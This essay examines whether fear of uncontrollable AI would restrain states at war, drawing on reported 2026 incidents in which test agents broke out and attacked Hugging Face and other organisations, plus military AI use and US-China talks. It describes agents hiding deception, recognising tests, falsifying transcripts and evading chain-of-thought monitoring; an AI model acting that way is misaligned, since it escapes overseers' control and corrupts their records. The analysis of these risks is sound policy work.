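Rare failures also add up. At a rate of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, an army that ran 10,000 agents would have about a 35% chance of at least one unauthorised attack, if the runs were independent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were far from independent, because each discovery spread to hundreds of others. Engineers who tested agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate the risk of using them together.

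### What a test can show

Before using a system, an army would want to know whether it could call the system back. The obvious way to find out is to test it, and these incidents happened during tests. To learn whether a system can get out, engineers have to let it try, and if their barrier has a flaw they don't know about, the test becomes a small release. Passing shows only that the system didn't find a way out under those conditions. Anthropic has since added a test with a faulty set-up and no legitimate solution, like the ones that went wrong, which should catch a repeat of the same failure. OpenAI accepts that future incidents may not resemble this one.

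Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. If a system behaves well because it has recognised a test, engineers can learn little from the result about what it would do in battle. In Anthropic's incidents, Claude made the opposite error and took real companies for part of an exercise. A military system could similarly mistake a real city for part of an exercise.

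Engineers currently get their best view of a model from its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI found that the agents' reasoning in July was explicit about their attempts at deception. The company was not monitoring that reasoning during these tests, but it estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This advantage may not last. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that training a model not to write about cheating could teach it to cheat without writing about it, and Anthropic says that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance. Other records are not fully reliable either. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale.

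### Why an army's system might resemble the test version

OpenAI found that its models' rate of attacks on computer infrastructure during these tests could fall more than a hundredfold when it restored the instructions and software that surround its public product. That is good news for ordinary users but matters less for an army, which would have no use for a cyber agent that refused to break into computers. The military version would probably resemble the stripped-down one that attacked Hugging Face.

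If an army found safeguards that worked this well, fear would no longer restrain it. Cutting the risk of losing control from 10% to 0.1% would raise the C needed for restraint in the even war from 2.2 to about 299. Releasing the system would be reasonable for a government that had truly reduced the risk. But a government that had measured the reduction on last year's models, or in tests that the system recognised, would release it just as readily, even though the actual risk might not have fallen.

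OpenAI has also changed its rules so that, for the most severe alarms, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule might have prevented the attack on 27 June. An army would find it harder to accept, because an enemy could try to trigger false alarms to shut down the army's systems at the start of an offensive.

### The pauses of summer 2026

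On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible for the attack. In August it paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and Anthropic then became the second leading company to reveal such a pause (Nolan, 2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), Anthropic had suspended outside cyber tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of the riskier parts of their training. On 26 August OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI had also stopped much of its work on its next model, Astra, until it met stricter security rules, because it thought Astra might have critical cyber abilities.

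No treaty required either company to pause, so the pauses look like a small example of self-enforcing restraint. Anthropic's is the better example because it revealed its pause only at the end of August, when most of the training had resumed, so it could hardly have been trying to trade restraint with its rivals. Earlier in 2026 it had also dropped safety policy commitments that many people had read as a promise to pause alone, so it was not simply keeping an old promise.

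But the companies also had to worry about customers, courts and regulators. Events in early July help to separate these motives. The outage of 4 July, which hit OpenAI's own service, came closest of any event in the episode to harming only OpenAI, and cyber tests resumed within three days. The longer pauses came after the agents had harmed another company and the public had heard about it. This suggests fear of outsiders' reactions played a large part. But by late July OpenAI's leaders also knew much more about what the agents could do, and that alone might have changed their minds.

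The pauses were partial, and both companies meant to resume the work once they had better safeguards. Armies did much the same with chlorine after 1915, improving their masks and shells and continuing to use gas. A pause of a few weeks also harms a company far less than it might harm an army in the middle of a battle.

### Whether warnings slow a race

Under Tan's cancellation effect, a limited disaster will not slow a race by itself, and the saviour premium may even speed it up. The one exception Tan allows is a warning bad enough to make governments change the racers' incentives, for instance by penalizing unsafe deployment or making the winner share the prize.

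This argument treats a warning as information about how bad a catastrophe would be. The incidents of 2026 were mainly evidence about how likely developers are to lose control, which is a separate quantity in Tan's model. The table shows how large the prize must be before each of two states deploys in the earlier example, where the winner takes all, building the system costs 9 and a catastrophe costs 100.

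| What the warning teaches both states | First state deploys above | Second state deploys above |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new (each system is 90% safe) | 10 | 10 |
| A catastrophe would cost 200 | 10 | 10 |
| Both systems are only 80% safe | About 11 | About 11 |
| Only the first state's system is 80% safe | About 24 | Any prize, even zero |

A warning about both systems slows the race a little, while a warning about only one slows its owner a lot. Deploying that system would now be more dangerous than letting the rival go first. But the same warning speeds up the rival, which now believes it must deploy to stop the more dangerous system.

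The companies' conduct fits parts of both stories. Anthropic responded to OpenAI's failure by checking its own tests, as a state would if it thought the warning applied to everyone. Yet its first report also listed how its incidents differed from OpenAI's, and if Anthropic had stopped there, it might have concluded that it was the safer of the two. The fourth case and the September assessment made that conclusion harder to hold.

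States at war would hide their failures, so each government would know only about its own near-disasters. That might make it more cautious without giving it a reason to go first. But neither side would learn from the other's failures, and an army whose systems shared a flaw with the enemy's might never look for it. Anthropic found its break-ins because OpenAI had published, and two of the victims did not know anything had happened.

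Warnings also depend on systems failing early and visibly. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The agents in July left tens of thousands of messages behind. More capable ones might leave fewer, and an army that saw no failures would probably take that as evidence that it controlled its systems.

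## Governments and armies: what they do and say about AI they may not control

The AI companies' failures of 2026 happened during tests, which the companies could stop. Armies use AI in battle, where stopping a system may lead to deaths, and they publish little about what goes wrong. But their choices show how they weigh speed against reliability. The American and Chinese governments have also begun to talk to each other about losing control of AI.

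### AI in the wars in Ukraine and Iran

Drones now do much of the fighting in Ukraine. The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) cites an estimate that they cause about 70% of Russian casualties. Human pilots steer most of them, but jamming can cut a pilot's link, so both armies have added software that lets a drone recognise its target and finish the attack alone. Nothing public suggests that either army has held back this software for fear of losing control of it. Neither has much reason to hold it back, since a drone that picks the wrong target does its damage in one place and cannot spread.

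The United States used AI mainly to choose targets and plan strikes in its air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven Smart System puts radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications on a single map, and image-recognition models mark possible targets. An officer picks one, and the software compares the aircraft or missiles that could hit it by distance, fuel and time to strike. The software also suggests weapons and assesses the legal grounds for a strike, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. Anthropic's Claude, which became part of the system in late 2024, helped officers list and rank targets.

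*What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the American policy institute CSIS, reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. In earlier exercises, about 20 people using Maven had matched a targeting staff of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or roughly one every four minutes.

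Officers are supposed to review every target. Many work at once, so the average doesn't show how long each review took. A researcher at Chatham House, a British policy institute, told reporters that approval could become "a mere formality" if people simply accept what the machine proposes. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the same risk arising as AI tools become a normal part of military work. This would be a passive loss of control, in which people keep the formal power to decide but stop using it.

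The clearest error of the campaign may not have involved AI. On the first day, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare reports that American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school long before. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Whatever the cause, the harm did not make American commanders fear blowback, because it fell on Iranians. On 9 March the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a permanent programme, and the Pentagon's next budget request included $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system.

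None of this directly tests whether shared fear restrains both sides. Maven proposes strikes and its operators can switch it off, so it is not an uncontrollable AI. As far as outsiders know, Iran had nothing comparable to threaten the United States with.

### What has been held back, and why

No public evidence shows that a government has withheld an AI system from either war because it feared losing control of it. This is only weak evidence that none has done so, because armies keep such decisions secret. The American decision in 2003 not to attack Iraq's banks, for example, became public only six years later.

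The known cases of restraint came from companies, and fear of uncontrollable AI was not the reason. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for "any lawful use", because it wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. OpenAI, which made its own deal with the Pentagon, said it would not supply the department's intelligence agencies for the time being. The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Backlash After Pentagon AI Deal* reports that OpenAI's concern was legal surveillance.

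The Pentagon worried about losing control of its AI to the supplier. iTnews' *AI contract restrictions could threaten military missions, US official says* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, on contracts he had reviewed. He feared that if an operator broke the supplier's terms, a model might "just stop in the middle of an operation". *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the department was close to moving all its classified AI work off Claude and was introducing other leading models tuned for military use. *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes documents suggesting that the Pentagon wanted a model that would rarely refuse a military request.

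A commander has good reason to want a model that refuses less, because a weapon that refuses orders is unreliable. But refusal also limited the damage in one of Anthropic's accidental break-ins, when the company's newest model stopped after concluding that its target was real. A model that refuses less might therefore seem more controllable to the officers who use it but be more likely to do unintended harm.

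### The American strategy and the nearest Chinese text

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a new AI strategy for the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the defence department. In it the department tells its leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026).

The memorandum doesn't define alignment. AI researchers use the word for whether a system pursues the aims its makers intended, but officials also use it for agreement between offices, and either meaning would fit the paragraph, which is about speed. The ambiguity matters less given the rest of the document, which lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, sets up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not fixed by law, and calls for officials to approach risk "as if we were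 at war". It doesn't mention losing control of a system, though it refers to classified annexes that might. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth promised "a wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress".

The department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons restrains this haste. It calls for appropriate human judgement over the use of force and for designs that limit the consequences of failure. The memorandum doesn't withdraw the directive, but it orders officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy.

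The most worrying instruction is probably the target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. OpenAI's staff took about eight weeks to connect the first signs of escaping agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its earliest break-in. Both companies were examining their own models using their own records. An army that met the 30-day target could be using a model well before its maker discovered a serious fault.

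The strategy ranks speed above caution for military AI in general, and does not specify how large a risk would reverse the ranking. In the even war, a government that preferred to release at a 10% risk of losing control would imply that its C was below 2.2. It would be unfair to infer that number from the memorandum, which is about chatbots, planning software and drones, where losing control might mean losing one battle. A government could hurry to adopt all of these and still dread a cyber agent that copied itself, but it might also become used to treating caution as an obstacle.

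The summer's incidents did not change this direction. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the administration responded by developing secret safety measures with the companies. On 31 August, about six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, the Pentagon announced that it had added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to its staff AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). This integration had long been expected, however, and an office chatbot is not a cyber agent.

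On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots, the first new command since Space Command in 2019. C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) says the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology. In MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), Hegseth says the lesson of the war in Ukraine was the need for a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt". The Pentagon doesn't expect to create the command for about a year.

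China does not usually publish orders of this kind. The nearest public text is a 2021 position paper on regulating military uses of AI. War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence publication, quotes its warning that AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation", escalate conflicts and damage the global strategic balance. These are dangers of war between states rather than of a system escaping. The paper was addressed to other governments, so it is weaker evidence of what Chinese officers believe than an order to them would be. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. An Atlantic Council analyst told the American broadcaster VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies.

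### Whether war makes armies accept less reliable AI

Kempkey and colleagues give the fullest argument that war would make states less cautious. They warn of hasty deployment, wider permissions, and early choices that may be hard to reverse because an army builds its other systems around them. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic illustrates this last problem. Michael said that he could not simply switch on other models, because each had to be fitted into classified networks. The department needed roughly half a year to replace Anthropic, which would be far too slow if a model had begun to act against its operators.

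Kempkey and colleagues also describe a danger that no single army could remove by improving its own AI system. In a war involving several states and armed groups, many AI systems may interact and escalate or collude in ways that nobody designed. Testing one side's system alone would not reveal this. The danger would be greatest in proxy wars and in regional wars with many parties. The pressure to give AI systems wider permissions would be strongest in a long war in a fragile state, where a government short of staff may hand intelligence and administrative work to machines and have fewer people left to supervise them.

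Their argument assumes that leaders fear an unreliable system less than they fear losing the war, which in the even war means that C is too low to restrain them. It also assumes that making a system safer makes it slower or weaker. If good safeguards had little effect on speed or strength, a commander would have no reason to skip them. They want others to test both assumptions.

Both assumptions could be wrong, and war might instead make commanders warier of systems they cannot predict. American conduct in Iran gives this some support, since officers kept the formal power to approve strikes. But the United States was much stronger than Iran, which made that power easier to keep. The dispute with Anthropic also suggests that an army asking for a predictable system may mostly want an obedient one.

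The researchers put no numbers on any of this because they think it too speculative. They also doubt that war would add much to the pressure of ordinary competition. The January strategy gives some reason for this doubt, because Hegseth told officials, seven weeks before the fighting with Iran began, to weigh risk as if at war. If a government adopts wartime standards in peacetime, a war may change its behaviour less than the theory predicts, but only because it had already given up much of its caution.

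### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

| Date | What the leaders agreed | Form | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Each government's written summary | None |
| September 2026 | To keep talking about AI risks, with a channel for incidents | Each government's written summary, in different words | None |
| November 2026 | Humans should take part in military decisions that involve AI | An American minister's account on television | None |

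Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made the first of these statements in Lima. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that Washington had pressed Beijing for months to overcome its resistance to nuclear talks, so even a one-sentence statement was an achievement. But few leaders want to give a machine the power to start a nuclear war, so neither side had to abandon a plan it valued to make this promise.

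AI agents broke into real organisations in the summer before the September 2026 US-China summit. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), concern about catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda. In its summary, China said that "AI must be kept under human control". In its own summary, the US announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which uses the administration's preferred name for AI.

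War on the Rocks classes these steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary arrangements that help rivals avoid misunderstanding. It notes that they limit neither country's AI and come with no enforcement or verification. They may still be useful, because a quick call could clear up an error such as a false intelligence report. According to War on the Rocks, one written by AI nearly started a war between the United States and China during the American campaign against Iran.

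The channel needs a good deal of work before either government could use it to warn the other about a runaway system. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. He thought unauthorised access by an autonomous agent was a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Under Chan's threshold, a government might not report an escape until it had caused serious harm. Sputnik's *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), from Russian state media, links to a report of 11 November that the dialogue had begun.

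Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The leaders were able to agree on a text when they wanted one, since at the same summit Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin stated in writing that a nuclear war could not be won and should not be fought, according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). In an account by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reported in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", but did not mention military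 decisions.

Bessent's wording would allow nearly everything an army might want to do. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he says neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". The American strikes on Iran would have met that standard, since an officer approved the targets. So would a general's decision to release a self-spreading cyber agent. Control is lost afterwards, when the operators can no longer stop the agent, so the understanding between Trump and Xi addresses the danger that a machine will start a war but not that people will release one they cannot recall.

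### How such measures fare in war

Russia's conduct under the Vienna Document shows how confidence-building measures can fail when states go to war. The document, which European governments last renegotiated in 2011, commits them to share information about their armed forces and to explain unusual military activity. In February 2022 Ukraine used the document's procedures to ask Russia about the troops gathering near the border, and Russia did not answer. In 2023, a year into the full-scale invasion, Russia announced that it would stop sharing the information altogether.

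The Document did not restrain Russia, but it may have helped Russia's neighbours a little. War on the Rocks argues that a state's departure from agreed habits can be an early warning, and Russia's silence in February 2022 fits this. A channel for reporting AI incidents could give a similar warning, since a government that suddenly stopped using it might be preparing something. The warning would help the other side defend itself, but might also lead it to release its own AI system first.

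Cold War measures lasted longer. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to avoid being drawn into fighting each other. In 1987 they added centres for reducing nuclear risk, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises. But in all these cases the two governments were at peace with each other. The hotline helped them stay out of a war, which is a different task from keeping a weapon out of a war they are already fighting.

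A warning can sometimes work between enemies in battle, as the Allied commander's explanation of the gas accident at Anzio did. But that explanation was easy to believe because a German shell had caused the cloud. If an army reported that its own cyber agent had escaped and that the resulting attack on enemy networks was unintended, the enemy would have little evidence to check this against.

### What researchers and the public believe

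Roussel and colleagues bring together surveys showing that many people take the danger seriously. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of control, depending on how the question was asked. The median estimate for extinction alone was about 5%. A 2023 YouGov poll found that 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In a later poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

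Roussel and colleagues take such findings, along with public statements by researchers and governments, as evidence that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. The polls show that concern is common, but they cannot show a rise by themselves, because their questions differed and most were asked only once. The researchers were also mostly estimating how likely a disaster was, which corresponds to the risk in the even war. The cost, C, is how much worse the disaster would be than defeat, and no respondent was asked to compare the two. A person who fears extinction in peacetime might still accept some risk of it to avoid losing a war.

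The public and researchers would not decide whether to release an AI that might be uncontrollable. A worried public could push an elected government towards caution, but would probably not know in time that the government was considering a release. Researchers might have more influence, because an army needs some of them to build and run its systems, just as Hitler needed officials to carry out his demolition orders in 1945.

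Public opinion may also differ between China and the United States. In Ipsos polling published in Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, 83% of Chinese respondents expected AI products to bring more benefit than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Many respondents were probably thinking of everyday products, and a person can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear superintelligence. But the polling provides no evidence that public fear would restrain Beijing as much as it might restrain Washington.

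### Whether each side knows what the other fears

Chinese and American leaders say that humans should keep control of AI, and there is reason to think they mean it. A loss of control would threaten Xi's party as well as Trump's country. War on the Rocks notes that China treats AI as a danger to both the regime and international security. The September 2026 summit also suggests that the summer's incidents had reached the highest level of both governments.

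It is much less clear that either government fears its own systems enough to give up an advantage. In Shenzhen, Trump called the technology "almost completely good", though he added that it needed watching. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and said that the understanding on military decisions had nothing to do with competition. He presented the danger as coming mainly from the other side's AI. That is the reasoning behind Tan's saviour premium, in which fear of the rival's system becomes a reason to go faster. Bessent was also defending a trade policy, so his remarks may reflect his position on chip exports more than his expectations of AI.

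Each side therefore has to infer the other's fear from mixed signals. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 60% chance that American leaders are frightened enough to hold back in a war. Then they read Hegseth's strategy. If frightened leaders would sign such a document 30% of the time and unfrightened leaders 90% of the time, the Chinese estimate should fall to 33%. In the version of the even war in which a second release adds no risk, a side with a C of 5 should hold back only if it thinks the chance of enemy restraint is at least 49%. Reading the strategy would therefore be enough to move such a side from holding back to releasing.

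A public promise to keep humans in control would do little to reverse this. If 90% of frightened leaders and 80% of unfrightened ones would make that promise, hearing it raises the estimated chance that a leader is frightened only from 33% to 36%. All these probabilities are invented, and the example probably exaggerates how much can be learned from the strategy, which mostly concerns systems that cannot escape. But under most reasonable numbers the strategy would still be stronger evidence than the promise, because almost any government would make the promise, while a badly frightened one would hesitate to tell its army to worry less about alignment.

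Secrecy makes the problem worse. Whatever the White House arranged with the companies in August may have made American systems safer, but secret precautions cannot reassure a rival who doesn't know about them. To convince a rival that it was afraid, a government would have to do something that an unafraid government would be reluctant to do, such as delaying an important military system and showing the rival the test results that had frightened it. In peacetime, governments could share such evidence through the new dialogue, which is perhaps the best reason to build it quickly. Once a war began, each government would have strong reasons to hide those results, and its enemy would distrust any it released.
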